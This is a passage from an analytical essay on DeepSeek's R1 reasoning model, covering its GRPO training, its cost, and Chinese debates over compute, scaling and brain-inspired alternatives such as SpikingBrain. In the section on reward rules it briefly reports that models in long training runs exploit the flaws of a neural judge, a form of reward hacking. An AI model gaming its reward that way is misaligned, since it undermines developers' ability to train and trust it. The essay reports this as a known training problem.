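On 20 January 2025, less than a month after V3, DeepSeek released R1, a version of V3 that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI had released the first such model, o1, four months earlier and kept its method secret. R1 came close to o1 on mathematics and programming. Anyone could download it, and DeepSeek explained its training method. A week later Nvidia lost more than $600 billion of market value in one day, as the American think tank CSIS recounts in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Investors seem to have concluded that AI labs would need fewer chips.

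People in China drew several incompatible conclusions from R1, and its method partly supports each of them. Turning V3 into R1 took very little compute, but the method worked only because V3 was already a large model. R1 also uses far more compute than V3 to answer a question.

### Learning from answers that a program can check

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models. To make the first, R1-Zero, DeepSeek took V3 after pre-training, before it had been taught to behave like an assistant, and trained it by reinforcement learning without giving it worked solutions to imitate. In this kind of training, a model makes many attempts, successful ones are rewarded, and similar attempts become more likely. The prompt contained only instructions to reason first, then answer, and to mark where each part began and ended.

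DeepSeek set the rewards with simple rules. For a mathematics problem, a program compared the final answer with the known one, and for a programming problem, it ran the model's code on test cases. A smaller program checked the format, but nothing scored the reasoning itself. DeepSeek decided against using a neural network to judge answers, partly because models in long training runs find and exploit a judge's flaws and partly because retraining the judge would take more compute.

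The learning rule, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), scores several answers to one problem against each other. If the model writes G answers with rewards r_1 to r_G, answer i gets the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean of the rewards) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose the model writes four answers and only the first is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation 0.43. The right answer gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.7, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about −0.6. Training then makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely, by adjusting the parameters to increase the average over the group of

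min(ρ_i × A_i, clip(ρ_i) × A_i) − β × D

Here ρ_i is the probability of answer i under the adjusted model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. The clip function keeps ρ_i between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so once an answer's ratio reaches the limit, there is nothing to gain by pushing it further in that step. D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy of itself, and β sets the penalty for drifting. DeepSeek set β to only 0.001 and replaced the reference copy every 400 steps, which allowed the model to change a lot.

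Before GRPO, the usual method trained a second network, often as large as the model itself, to predict how much reward an answer would earn. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. In DeepSeek's comparison on a small model, the older method came close to GRPO after careful tuning, so GRPO's main benefit is that it saves memory and compute. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (*Nature*, 2025) recommends GRPO especially for training large models "with constrained resources". This fits the view that compute scarcity shaped DeepSeek's methods, although a lab with plenty of chips would also prefer not to train a second network.

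The starting model also matters under this formula. If every answer in a group is wrong, the answers all score the same and the model learns nothing from the problem. DeepSeek had the model write 16 answers to each problem. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has an 81% chance of getting it right at least once in 16 attempts. If it solves the problem 1% of the time, the chance falls to 15%, and at 0.1% it is under 2%.

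This may partly explain why DeepSeek's first attempts failed. It began with a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, and neither improved meaningfully on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students. Their answers became repetitive as they got longer. Models with 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion parameters improved substantially.

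### What R1 gained

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps of 32 problems each and generated about 5.3 million answers. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of 16 answers to each problem. The answers grew much longer, although no reward depended on length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. At step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped.

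R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes switched between Chinese and English partway through its reasoning. To make R1, DeepSeek first trained V3 on a few thousand readable examples, then applied reinforcement learning with an added reward for staying in one language. It then trained the model on a larger collection of examples that included writing and other general tasks. A last round of reinforcement learning also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. Those qualities can't be checked by rules, so DeepSeek used neural networks to score them after all, but only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps. In longer runs, these scores kept rising while the model got worse at programming.

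V3 and R1 have the same pre-trained base, so the differences between them come from the later training:

| Test | Subject | V3 | R1 | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 39.2 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 36.2 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 59.1 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| SimpleQA | Factual recall | 24.9 | 30.1 | 47.0 |

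R1's big gains were in mathematics and programming, where programs can check the answers. It stayed far behind o1 on factual recall, and its score on repairs to real software rose only from 42.0 to 49.2, partly because slow tests had kept DeepSeek from doing much reinforcement learning on such work.

The 2024 AIME problems were online before the cutoff for V3's training data. DeepSeek removed passages that matched test questions but concedes that it could not catch paraphrases. The 2025 AIME is a cleaner test because it took place after training. R1 solved 75% of it, o1 80%, and the average human participant about 41%. Most of R1's gain therefore seems to be real.

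Whether R1 learned to reason from OpenAI's models is harder to settle. Media reports in January 2025 said that OpenAI researchers suspected it had. DeepSeek told the *Nature* referees that R1 had not copied reasoning examples from OpenAI, but that V3's training data came from the web and so included some AI-written text. As a check, DeepSeek applied its method to Qwen2-Math-7B, an Alibaba model released before o1 that therefore could not have been trained on a reasoning model's output. The resulting model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own assistant version. Lewis Tunstall, one of the referees, said in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* that he couldn't be completely sure, but that other labs' replications suggested the method works well enough without copying.

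### What the $294,000 covers

The *Nature* supplement gave the first cost figure for R1. Training R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 H800s, or 101,000 chip-hours. Training R1 itself took another 41,000, and creating training examples took 5,000. At DeepSeek's usual assumption of $2 per chip-hour, the total of 147,000 chip-hours comes to $294,000.

The figure of about $300,000 covers only the step from V3 to R1, not the V3 base model. Together the two took about 2.9 million chip-hours, or $5.9 million. The text of Scientific American's article is correct on this point, but its subheading gives $300,000 as the cost of the whole model. The $300,000 also excludes preliminary experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model on A100s and the failed attempts with smaller models.

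R1's reinforcement learning used about 5% as many chip-hours as V3's training. It ran for less than two weeks on 512 chips, a quarter as many as V3 used. Hundreds of Chinese organisations could have found that many chips of this kind, so R1 is weaker evidence than V3 of how compute scarcity affects a lab. R1 also required a strong base model of several hundred billion parameters, and those were scarce.

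DeepSeek also showed how a lab without such a model could benefit from one. It distilled R1 into smaller Alibaba and Meta models, using 800,000 training examples that R1 had generated. A distilled Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME. A base model of the same size that DeepSeek trained directly with reinforcement learning, for more than 10,000 steps, scored only 47.0%. A distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9%, about three times GPT-4o's score.

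So a lab with few chips can train a model to reason well with little compute if someone else has trained the large teacher and lets others use it. DeepSeek drew the same conclusion, and added in the *Nature* supplement that going beyond human intelligence "may still require more powerful base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning". This is close to the argument for the scaling route, though many people took the paper as evidence against it.

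### The cost moves to inference

DeepSeek tested R1 on 366 problems from mathematics competitions held in 2024. R1 solved 61.8% of them and wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem. GPT-4o, which answers without long reasoning, solved 24.7% with an average of 711 tokens. R1 wrote more tokens for harder problems, from fewer than 100 for a trivial sum to more than 18,000 for the hardest questions.

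R1 performs roughly 74 billion operations per token, two for each of its 37 billion active parameters. At 8,793 tokens, answering a competition problem takes about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ operations. Answering some 5 billion such problems would take as much compute as DeepSeek used to train V3. A service that handled 100 million problems a day would reach that total in about seven weeks. If R1's answers were as short as GPT-4o's, matching V3's training compute would take 63 billion problems, or about 21 months at the same rate.

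The crossover would come sooner if measured in chip time, because memory bandwidth limits inference, so a chip performs fewer operations per second than in training. V3's compressed attention only partly solves this problem.

Simply spending more compute on inference doesn't produce the same gain. GPT-4o's score on the 2024 AIME rose only from 9.3% to 13.4% when DeepSeek let it answer each question 64 times and took the most common answer. Separate attempts can't build on each other, whereas R1 can go back over an earlier step and correct it. A lab has to do the reinforcement learning first, which also consists largely of generating answers, and R1-Zero generated millions of them in training.

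Two months before R1, reports were circulating that American labs were getting diminishing returns from ever larger pre-training runs, and o1 suggested a shift towards heavier inference. The newsletter Interconnected argued at the time that if this continued, the most advanced training chips would matter less and the chip controls would gradually become less effective, to China's advantage. It still considered an early end to scaling improbable.

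The argument holds for the type of chip, since Chinese firms could still buy the H20, which suits inference, in January 2025. It doesn't follow that they would need fewer chips. A company that replaced an ordinary model of V3's size with R1 would need many more to serve the same number of users asking the same questions.

### Before R1: cheap engineering and a retreat from large models

Kai-Fu Lee made the best-known Chinese case for efficiency in 2024. He was a former head of Google in China who had founded the model company 01.AI and funded more than a dozen other AI companies. In an interview at a business conference in late November, published as KrASIA's *Kai-Fu Lee on AI’s next frontier*, he said that the scaling law still held but that each small gain now cost ten times as much as the last. He put the cost of training GPT-4 at $100 million and imagined it rising to $100 billion by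 GPT-7. He said OpenAI might spend that much, but "this isn’t a suitable direction for China".

Lee's alternative was to make good models so cheap that Chinese entrepreneurs could build products on them. 01.AI charged 0.99 yuan (about 14 cents) per million tokens for its model Yi-Lightning, roughly one five-hundredth of the $75 that GPT-4 had cost not long before. Lee attributed much of the saving to designing the model and the software that serves it together. For instance, the system stored calculation results it might need again, so it could use cheap memory in place of GPUs.

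According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese company trained GPT-4 rival with just 2,000 GPUs*, Lee said 01.AI had trained Yi-Lightning for $3 million, and he named limited access to GPUs under American rules as the first of his company's constraints. In TechRadar's fuller version of his remark on scaling, he said he believed in the scaling law but thought excellent, detailed engineering could spare a company from spending a billion dollars on training.

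Lee therefore accepted that the scaling law describes how models improve, but he rejected it as a business plan. 01.AI had acted on that view well before R1. In a later interview that Longport republished, he said the company decided in May or June 2024 to abandon a very large model, Yi-X-Large, after its smaller predecessor turned out to be neither fast nor cheap.

In December 2024, 01.AI began moving the staff who trained its largest models into a joint laboratory led by Alibaba. On 7 January 2025, two weeks before R1's release, Lee said that only technology giants could afford to train such models and that 01.AI would not train anything larger than Yi-Lightning. In KrASIA's *Kai-Fu Lee sets the record straight on 01.AI’s pivot*, he insisted that the decision did not come from doubt about scaling laws. He said the company needed revenue, and that employees who still dreamed of AGI were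 welcome to join the new laboratory.

Chip controls are only part of this explanation. 01.AI rented its computing from cloud companies and owned no GPUs. By January Lee was talking mostly about money, and a start-up in a country without chip restrictions would have faced the same financial constraints. He also said in November that several other Chinese companies had already moved from pre-training to other work, and that only a few of the many companies in China's "war of a hundred models" remained.

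Belief in AGI persisted in Chinese industry. An early-2025 essay in ChinaTalk, written as a debate between a believer and a sceptic, quotes the founders of several start-ups who had made AGI their goal. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI called it the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Investors were less keen on the goal. The venture capitalist Allen Zhu Xiaohu had dismissed AGI advocates as "delusional" in 2024 and saw no point in dealing with Chinese start-ups that built models in pursuit of AGI.

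### What people in China made of R1

By February 2025 Zhu was saying "DeepSeek is almost making me believe in AGI." He was not fully convinced, but this was a striking change for an investor who had refused even to talk to these companies. Others did not change their minds. ChinaTalk contrasts Zhu with Robin Li, chief executive of the search company Baidu, who said that the most powerful AI was far from AGI and that nobody knew how to get there.

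Many concluded that better algorithms could offset the embargo, including executives at Tencent, the company behind the messaging service WeChat. According to Jiemian's *Tencent reports robust 2024 results with strong Q4, doubling down on AI*, Tencent's chairman, Pony Ma, praised DeepSeek's efficiency and credited Chinese engineers with a cost advantage. His colleague James Mitchell told investors that the industry had once expected every new generation of models to need more GPUs. "That period of time ended with the breakthroughs that DeepSeek demonstrated," he said, according to Data Center Dynamics.

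This is right about a given level of capability. After R1, a company needed much less compute to match o1 than it would have expected before. But DeepSeek published the method, so American labs could use it too, and they had more chips to use it on. CSIS cites Epoch AI's estimates that better algorithms roughly triple what labs can do with a given amount of compute each year, while the compute itself grows 4.6-fold. Over two years, a lab with a fixed stock of chips would gain a factor of 9 from algorithms alone, while a lab that also kept up with the growth in compute would gain a factor of about 190. The second lab would end up 21 times ahead, the same lead it would have had without any algorithmic improvement. To close the gap, a Chinese lab with fewer chips would need algorithmic improvements that its rivals lacked or could not use.

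The fiercest public exchange followed Dario Amodei's essay defending the export controls. Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible* collects reactions from WeChat groups of Chinese engineers, product managers and investors. Many thought Amodei wasn't entirely wrong but had left out inconvenient facts. One wrote that blowing out someone else's candle would not make Amodei's shine brighter. An intellectual property lawyer doubted that training a model on another model's outputs legally counted as copying.

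One engineer, whom the newsletter doesn't name, wrote a full reply. He denied that R1 was a Chinese miracle. He argued that any team with enough money and engineering skill could have reached the same point in 2024 or 2025 by following a known path of larger models, lower costs and reinforcement learning, and that DeepSeek happened to get there first. Even without OpenAI's data, he thought, DeepSeek could have reached the level of R1-Zero, because research papers, open code and good engineering practice had spread around the world. He concluded that this spread was irreversible, and that export controls might delay some breakthroughs but AI would develop as infrastructure that no country could monopolise, like energy or cloud computing.

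The point about OpenAI's data has held up fairly well, given DeepSeek's later test on Qwen2-Math-7B and the replications that Tunstall mentions. The rest of the reply is weaker against Amodei than it looks. The engineer grants that the controls slow Chinese teams down, and Amodei's case depends mainly on delay. In the reply's summary, Amodei feared what would happen if China had millions of advanced chips by 2026 or 2027. He thought that if China lacked them, the United States might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one by using strong models to help build stronger ones. Doubting that a lead can grow this way would be a good reason to think the delay hardly matters, but the engineer never argues that point. He says that diffusion will continue whether the world ends up with one AI power or two, which Amodei could accept.

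The reply is also weak evidence for the idea that algorithms can replace chips. A team with "sufficient capital" can pay for compute, and the engineer's own path includes larger models. He was arguing that China could not be shut out of AI, which leaves open how much compute AGI requires.

Mu-ming Poo, a neuroscientist and academic director of a brain science centre at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, agreed with the engineer that R1 was not a fundamental invention. He was speaking to the newspaper Liberation Daily, in an interview that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated as *Mu-ming Poo*. He called backpropagation (the method that calculates how to adjust a network's parameters) and the transformer (the design behind today's language models) advances "from 0 to 1", and R1 an advance "from 1 to 100", made at unprecedented speed. He thought that "1 to 100" advances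 might have the greater impact, and he saw R1 as an example of China's historic strength in putting new technologies to wide use.

Poo's classification seems right for R1, since OpenAI had already shown that a model could learn to reason in this way, but it is a little unfair to DeepSeek's researchers. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that R1 might have inspired almost all the work on reinforcement learning in language models in 2025. CSIS judged that DeepSeek had made breakthroughs of its own and rediscovered others that American firms had kept secret.

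Poo's view matters for the question of scaling because it makes R1's success compatible with doubts about language models. DeepSeek could have brought an existing technology to its most useful form while the next step from 0 to 1 still had to come from something else. Poo expected language models and brain-inspired AI to converge within five years as humanoid robots took off. His view also implies a large demand for compute, though the interview's summary doesn't mention it. Going from 1 to 100 means serving a great many people, and R1 needs thousands of tokens for each hard question they ask.

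This leads to the opposite reading of R1, that it made compute more valuable. The clearest advocates of this reading in early 2025 were American. Amodei argued that companies spend more on training when it becomes more efficient, because a more intelligent model is worth so much to them that they put all the savings into building one. CSIS used his argument to reject the claim that DeepSeek had made large numbers of advanced chips unnecessary. R1 gives companies a second reason to value compute, because its method lets them use extra inference to get better answers. Neither reason guarantees higher spending, since a company that cares only about a fixed task, such as answering routine customer questions, may well keep the savings.

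### Did Chinese firms plan to buy less?

After R1's release, Alibaba announced the largest investment plan of any Chinese company, which suggests that it did not believe R1 had made large quantities of compute unnecessary. On 20 February 2025, a month after the release, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told analysts that "our first and foremost goal is to pursue AGI", as Fortune (2025) reported. Four days later Alibaba (2025) announced that it would invest at least 380 billion yuan ($53 billion) in cloud computing and AI infrastructure over three years, more than it had spent on AI and cloud computing in the previous decade.

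Lee had said only three months earlier that spending vast sums on uncertain outcomes did not fit the habits of Chinese technology giants. Alibaba was by then planning something close to that, but its plan was safer because it could rent the new capacity to cloud customers even if AGI never came. The company presented cloud computing as its clearest source of AI revenue. In a statement in *AliViews*, on Alibaba's news site Alizila, Wu promised aggressive investment in infrastructure and listed AI models separately. According to another report in Fortune (2025), the company did not say how it would divide the money or which projects it would support. Alibaba's stock exchange filing classes the plan as a forward-looking statement, which commits the company to very little.

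Tencent's executives said explicitly that DeepSeek had reduced the need for GPUs, but the company still planned to spend more. Its capital expenditure had risen by 221% in 2024, to 76.7 billion yuan ($10.7 billion), or 12% of revenue. RTÉ reported that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, expected capital expenditure to be in the "low teens" as a percentage of revenue in 2025, with revenue also growing. Jiemian estimated that it could exceed 100 billion yuan, an increase of about 30%.

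Tencent's different needs for training and inference explain the apparent contradiction. Its spending in the last quarter of 2024 was up 386% on a year earlier, which Jiemian attributes largely to GPUs for inference. Mitchell's remark concerned training, where Tencent was getting more out of the GPUs it already had and did not need to add them as fast as it had expected. Efficiency reduced demand for GPUs in training, but demand for inference grew by more.

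| | Before R1 | Plan after R1 |
|---|---|---|
| 01.AI | Dropped its larger model in mid-2024 and handed large-scale training to a laboratory led by Alibaba | Train nothing larger than Yi-Lightning (stated two weeks before R1) |
| Alibaba | Spent less on AI and cloud in ten years than it now planned for three | At least 380 billion yuan over three years |
| Tencent | 76.7 billion yuan of capital expenditure in 2024 | "Low teens" share of revenue in 2025, perhaps over 100 billion yuan |

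These plans are good evidence that the large firms did not expect to need less compute, but poor evidence that R1 made them want more, because Tencent and Alibaba had both turned towards heavier spending before it appeared. Tencent's jump came in the quarter before R1's release. Alibaba's revenue from AI products had grown at triple-digit rates for six quarters in a row, and Lee said in early January that Alibaba had already decided to pursue very large models aggressively. R1 may have made the plans bigger or easier to justify to shareholders. Some buyers may also have wanted to stock up before Washington tightened the rules again.

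In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China launched a five-year programme of 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) for the whole AI industry, from chips and data to robotics and biological manufacturing. ChinaTalk's sceptic thinks cautious state bankers will spread the money thinly over safe projects, and its believer answers that the bank named large computing centres as a priority.

Even Alibaba's plan, at just under $18 billion a year, was moderate by American standards. ChinaTalk compares this with 2024 spending of $77.8 billion at Amazon, $75.6 billion at Microsoft and $52.6 billion at Google. The essay's two voices, a believer and a sceptic, disagree about the cause. The believer says Chinese companies would build clusters of 100,000 chips if the export controls let them buy the chips. The sceptic replies that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several such clusters,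 but scattered them over many small, underused sites because no investor believed in AGI strongly enough to bring them together. ChinaTalk sides with the sceptic overall, particularly about the government, which it found more interested in applications than in AGI.

The two explanations can apply to different companies. DeepSeek's engineers blamed regulation for the size of V3's cluster, which fits the believer's explanation. 01.AI gave up because it could not afford to continue. Alibaba had the money and, if Wu meant what he said, the conviction, but the best new Nvidia chip it could legally import was the H20, which it could import for only another two months.

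## Scientists who doubted scaling before the chip controls

Some well-known Chinese AI scientists had decided that larger models were the wrong route to AGI before US export controls stopped Chinese labs from buying Nvidia's best chips. The most outspoken is Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) and heads Peking University's AI institute. He formed his views while working on computer vision as a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Lecture slides tracing his career, *小时浅谈人工智能*, date his turn to cognitive science and common-sense reasoning to 2010. From that year he also led a team under a US Department of Defense programme for university research, which funded some of the early work on what many now regard as a Chinese alternative to scaling.

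### Small data, big tasks

By 2017 Zhu was using a crow and a parrot to explain his position to Chinese readers. Researchers in Japan had filmed a wild crow that learned to drop nuts it could not crack onto a road, where cars crushed them. Because the road was dangerous, the crow then moved to a pedestrian crossing and collected the nuts when the traffic stopped. It learned this without labelled examples, and one bad mistake would have killed it. Zhu estimated that a crow's brain is less than 1% of the size of a human's and runs on 0.1 to 0.2 watts. A parrot can repeat sentences but can't connect them to anything in the world. Zhu thought the chatbots of the time were like that, though he granted that such systems might be good business.

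Zhu called the usual method of the time "big data for small tasks". Researchers chose one narrow task, such as recognising faces, defined a simple measure of success and trained a model on a huge number of examples. Zhu argued that such a model could not generalise, because nothing in its training required it to. He wanted "small data for big tasks", in which a system must handle a great many tasks with few examples of each.

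*Dark, Beyond Deep* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2020) sets out the argument in English. Its lead author, Yixin Zhu, is a former student of Zhu Songchun, the senior author. One example is a photograph of a kitchen. A person who looks at it expects water to come out of the kettle, understands that someone has stood the ketchup bottle upside down so that gravity will help the ketchup come out, and infers that there must be a glass table under the dog, which would otherwise be floating. None of this is in the pixels. Zhu, Gao and colleagues say that people fill it in from their knowledge of what objects are for, how physics works, what causes what, what others intend and what they value. They argue that AI needs the same knowledge and won't get it just from more data and more complex models.

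Zhu's group had some results to support this. In a 2015 experiment led by Yixin Zhu, a computer vision system saw a single example of someone shovelling earth and then had to choose a tool for the job. It picked a shovel from a set of tools, and ranked a pan first and a cup second among a set of household objects. It also worked out where to hold the object and which part should touch the earth. The system did generalise from very little data, but the researchers had built much of the necessary structure into it and tested only a few tasks.

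The crow is a weaker example than it looks, because evolution had prepared its brain over hundreds of millions of years. Zhu acknowledged this and replied that AI research usually concerns what an individual learns in a lifetime. But a supporter of scaling can say that training on trillions of words does for a language model roughly what evolution did for the crow, so the fair comparison is how quickly each learns something new afterwards.

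The phrase "small tasks" has also become outdated. *Dark, Beyond Deep* criticized systems that learn to sort images into categories. In May 2020, a month after it appeared, OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 showed that one large language model could attempt many different tasks after seeing a few examples in its prompt. Predicting the next word is nominally a single task, but it covers many others. Zhu's criticism that systems were too narrow no longer applied to such a model, though his doubts about causal reasoning and physical understanding still did.

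### What Zhu's institute has built

Zhu returned to China in 2020 and founded BIGAI that year, two years before the chip controls. CSET, the Georgetown research centre, says the institute stays out of very large language models by choice. CSET's *Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence* adds that Zhu considers such models methodologically misguided and economically infeasible. His objection to their cost applies with or without export controls.

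In an interview in January 2025, Zhu named three things a general AI must be able to do: handle an unlimited range of tasks, find tasks for itself in any situation, and act on its own values instead of following patterns in data (summarised in Yuan 2025, *Song-Chun Zhu*). BIGAI's attempt at such a system is Tong Tong, a simulated small girl in a simulated home, which the institute presented in January 2024. Unlike a chatbot, which waits for a request, Tong Tong is supposed to look around and notice what needs doing. In demonstrations it straightened a crooked picture and wiped up spilt milk without instructions. BIGAI compared its abilities to those of a three- or four-year-old child.

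The institute also devised the Tong Test, modelled on developmental tests for infants. The test covers vision, language, cognition, movement and learning, and separately assesses the system's values, from basic self-interest to the interests of a group.

These demonstrations are weak evidence that the route leads to AGI, partly because BIGAI built the agent, the home and the test. A simulated home contains only the objects and events its designers put there, so wiping up milk in one is much easier than in a stranger's kitchen. A three-year-old can also do a great deal that nobody thought to simulate. BIGAI quotes Zhu on its website as saying that today's popular models are "not truly intelligent". He may be right, but his institute hasn't yet shown a system that can do what those models do, or something comparably useful that they can't.

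### SpikingBrain: a brain-inspired model made from Qwen

Other Chinese sceptics look to neuroscience. The best technical example is *SpikingBrain* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2025), which the Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences released in September 2025. Xu Bo, the institute's director and one of the paper's two corresponding authors, has argued in public that language models neglect most of the brain's complexity. *SpikingBrain* presents two language models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 76 billion, of which 12 billion are active. The models save computation in two largely unrelated ways.

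The larger saving for long texts comes from linear attention. Ordinary attention weights the value v_s of every earlier token s by comparing its key k_s with a query q_t from the current token t. The model passes each comparison through an exponential function, so it has to redo all the comparisons for every new token. Linear attention leaves that function out, and the output becomes

o_t = Σ (q_t · k_s) v_s, summed over all tokens s up to t

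Since q_t is now just a common factor, the model can take it outside the sum and keep a running total of everything else:

S_t = S_(t−1) + k_tᵀ v_t,  o_t = q_t S_t

S is a fixed-size table of numbers, so memory use stays constant as the text grows. Each new token updates the table once and can then be discarded. For a text of 128,000 tokens, ordinary attention needs about 8 billion comparisons in each head, while linear attention needs 128,000 updates. An update takes more computation than a comparison, but linear attention still needs far less computation in total.

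The drawback is that a table of fixed size can't preserve every detail of a long text. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that linear attention is weak at exact recall, so in the smaller model they alternate it with layers that apply ordinary attention to roughly the last 4,000 tokens. The larger model also keeps full attention in four of its 28 layers. DeepSeek's sparse attention instead keeps an entry for every earlier token but reads only the most relevant ones.

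The second saving comes from spikes. A biological neuron is silent most of the time and fires a brief pulse when its input passes a threshold. SpikingBrain imitates this with the numbers that enter its matrix multiplications. For each such number x, it calculates

V = (average size of the inputs) / k,  s = round(x / V)

where V is the threshold, s is the number of spikes and k is a constant that controls how readily the neurons fire. If x is 2.6 times the threshold, s is 3. The system can send this as three spikes, or save time by writing 3 in binary, as 11, and sending two. If x is only 0.3 times the threshold, s is 0 and nothing happens. Multiplying a parameter by a spike just means adding it, or subtracting it if the spike is negative, and a silent neuron requires no arithmetic at all.

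With binary coding, the smaller model needs an average of 1.13 spikes per number. Pan and colleagues estimate that this takes 0.034 picojoules, while an ordinary 16-bit multiplication and addition takes 1.5, which makes the saving 43-fold. But DeepSeek had already trained V3 with 8-bit numbers, and an 8-bit operation takes 0.23 picojoules by the same estimate, so the saving over current practice is less than sevenfold. The saving also depends on chips that do nothing until a spike arrives. An ordinary GPU runs on a fixed clock, so on a GPU SpikingBrain uses the whole number s instead, which amounts to rounding. Pan and colleagues say their energy estimates assume idealised hardware, and *SpikingBrain2.0* (2026), the paper on the successor model, calls the reduction theoretical.

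The institute trained both models on hundreds of C550 GPUs from MetaX, a Chinese chip company two of whose employees co-wrote the paper. Training ran for more than two weeks without interruption. The smaller model used 23.4% of the chips' peak speed, compared with 25.8% for the same set-up on Nvidia A800s. That is a good result for a young chip, particularly since software problems forced the team to use older versions of its tools. Each percentage is a share of that chip's own peak, so the comparison doesn't show which chip is faster.

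The most quoted result is that SpikingBrain starts answering 100 times sooner than an ordinary model when given 4 million tokens. This figure is extrapolated, because the team could not time both models on a text that long. At 1 million tokens, the measured speed-up was 26.5 times. The team made these measurements on export-restricted Nvidia H100s. On MetaX chips, with texts of 128,000 tokens, the smaller SpikingBrain model ran between 1.4 and 2.75 times as fast as its ordinary counterpart.

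That counterpart is Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, and SpikingBrain began as a copy of it. The team replaced Qwen's attention with the cheaper kinds, reused its parameters and trained the result on another 150 billion tokens. To make the larger model, they also copied parts of Qwen many times to serve as experts. Pan and colleagues stress that this took only about 2% of the data that training from scratch would need. Alibaba, however, had trained Qwen on 18 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that took about

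6 × 7 × 10⁹ × 18 × 10¹² ≈ 7.6 × 10²³ FLOP

which is more than Chinchilla and 120 times what the conversion of the smaller model needed.

The conversion also made the model somewhat worse. The team tested each SpikingBrain model against Qwen2.5-7B with the same software, before adding the spikes:

| Test | Subject | SpikingBrain-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | SpikingBrain-76B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
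| MMLU | General knowledge | 65.8 | 74.2 | 73.6 | 75.3 |
| CMMLU | General knowledge, in Chinese | 71.6 | 81.7 | 78.8 | 81.5 |
| C-Eval | Chinese examinations | 69.8 | 81.6 | 78.9 | 81.7 |
| HellaSwag | Everyday situations | 70.9 | 72.8 | 73.3 | 73.4 |
| ARC-C | School science | 43.3 | 44.0 | 42.0 | 43.6 |

Even the 76-billion-parameter version scores slightly lower than the 7-billion-parameter model it came from on all five tests. The spikes lower its scores by another one or two points on average.

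SpikingBrain is useful evidence that Chinese chips can handle a moderately large training run lasting a few weeks, and that a lab can make an existing model much more efficient on very long texts. It provides little evidence for a non-scaling route to AGI, because nearly all the model's knowledge comes from an ordinary language model that Alibaba trained at scale. Linear attention also isn't distinctively brain-like. Pan and colleagues compare it to human memory, but they took the method from mainstream research and list Alibaba's Qwen team among those who mix it with other kinds of attention.

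### CSET's search for critics

Many others share Zhu and Xu's doubts. In *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, a CSET study published in January 2025, Hannas, Chang and colleagues collected public statements by senior Chinese scientists and concluded that an influential part of the country's AI community doubts that language models alone can lead to general AI. The scientists they quote hold quite different positions.

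Zhu takes an extreme position, comparing China's progress on language models to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is to reach the moon. Zeng Yi, who runs a brain-inspired AI laboratory at the Institute of Automation, believes that only a system that mirrors the structure of the human brain and the workings of evolution will achieve AGI. Li Wu, a neuroscientist at Beijing Normal University, says that expanding models from billions to hundreds of billions of parameters will not produce true intelligence. Harry Shum, a former Microsoft executive, agrees with the American critic Gary Marcus that the approach behind ChatGPT won't lead to AGI.

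Others want to add to language models rather than replace them. Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor who founded the model company Zhipu, says that the scaling law "still has a long way to go" but does not guarantee AGI, which he thinks also requires models to be embodied in the world. Huang Tiejun, the former director of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, also expects scaling to keep working, and wants to combine it with embodiment and brain-inspired AI. Zhang Yaqin, a former president of Baidu, wants to combine language models with explicit models of the physical world. Xu Bo and Mu-ming Poo think interaction with an environment will help language models develop towards AGI. These five doubt that scaling is sufficient, as do many American researchers, but they do not oppose it.

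Hannas and colleagues then looked for the same doubts in research papers. They searched CSET's database, in Chinese and English, for papers from 2021 onwards that mentioned both general AI and language models and whose authors were mainly Chinese. This produced 35 papers, and a web search added 43. The lead analyst rejected 15 as off topic. An expert reviewed the other 63 and chose 24 as examples of work on weaknesses that keep language models from reaching AGI.

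The 24 papers are a hand-picked sample, and the study includes no count of papers that express confidence in language models, so it can't show how common the doubts are. At least six of the 24 have Zhu Songchun as an author. Researchers can also work on a weakness of language models without giving up on them, and several of the papers are about adapting the models to new subjects or controlling their output. One is by Tang Jie and Yang Zhilin, and Yang later founded Moonshot AI to pursue AGI. Another, partly from BIGAI, describes an agent that acts in three-dimensional rooms and is built around an open language model.

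The study says that language models have no explicit mechanism for reasoning, and it describes attempts to improve their reasoning as a game of whack-a-mole. It treats the lack of a separate "reasoning engine" as the underlying problem. These judgements predate DeepSeek's R1, which came out the same month as the study. R1 doesn't refute every criticism in the study, but its results in mathematics show that large gains in reasoning were possible without such an engine.

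### What the state says it is funding

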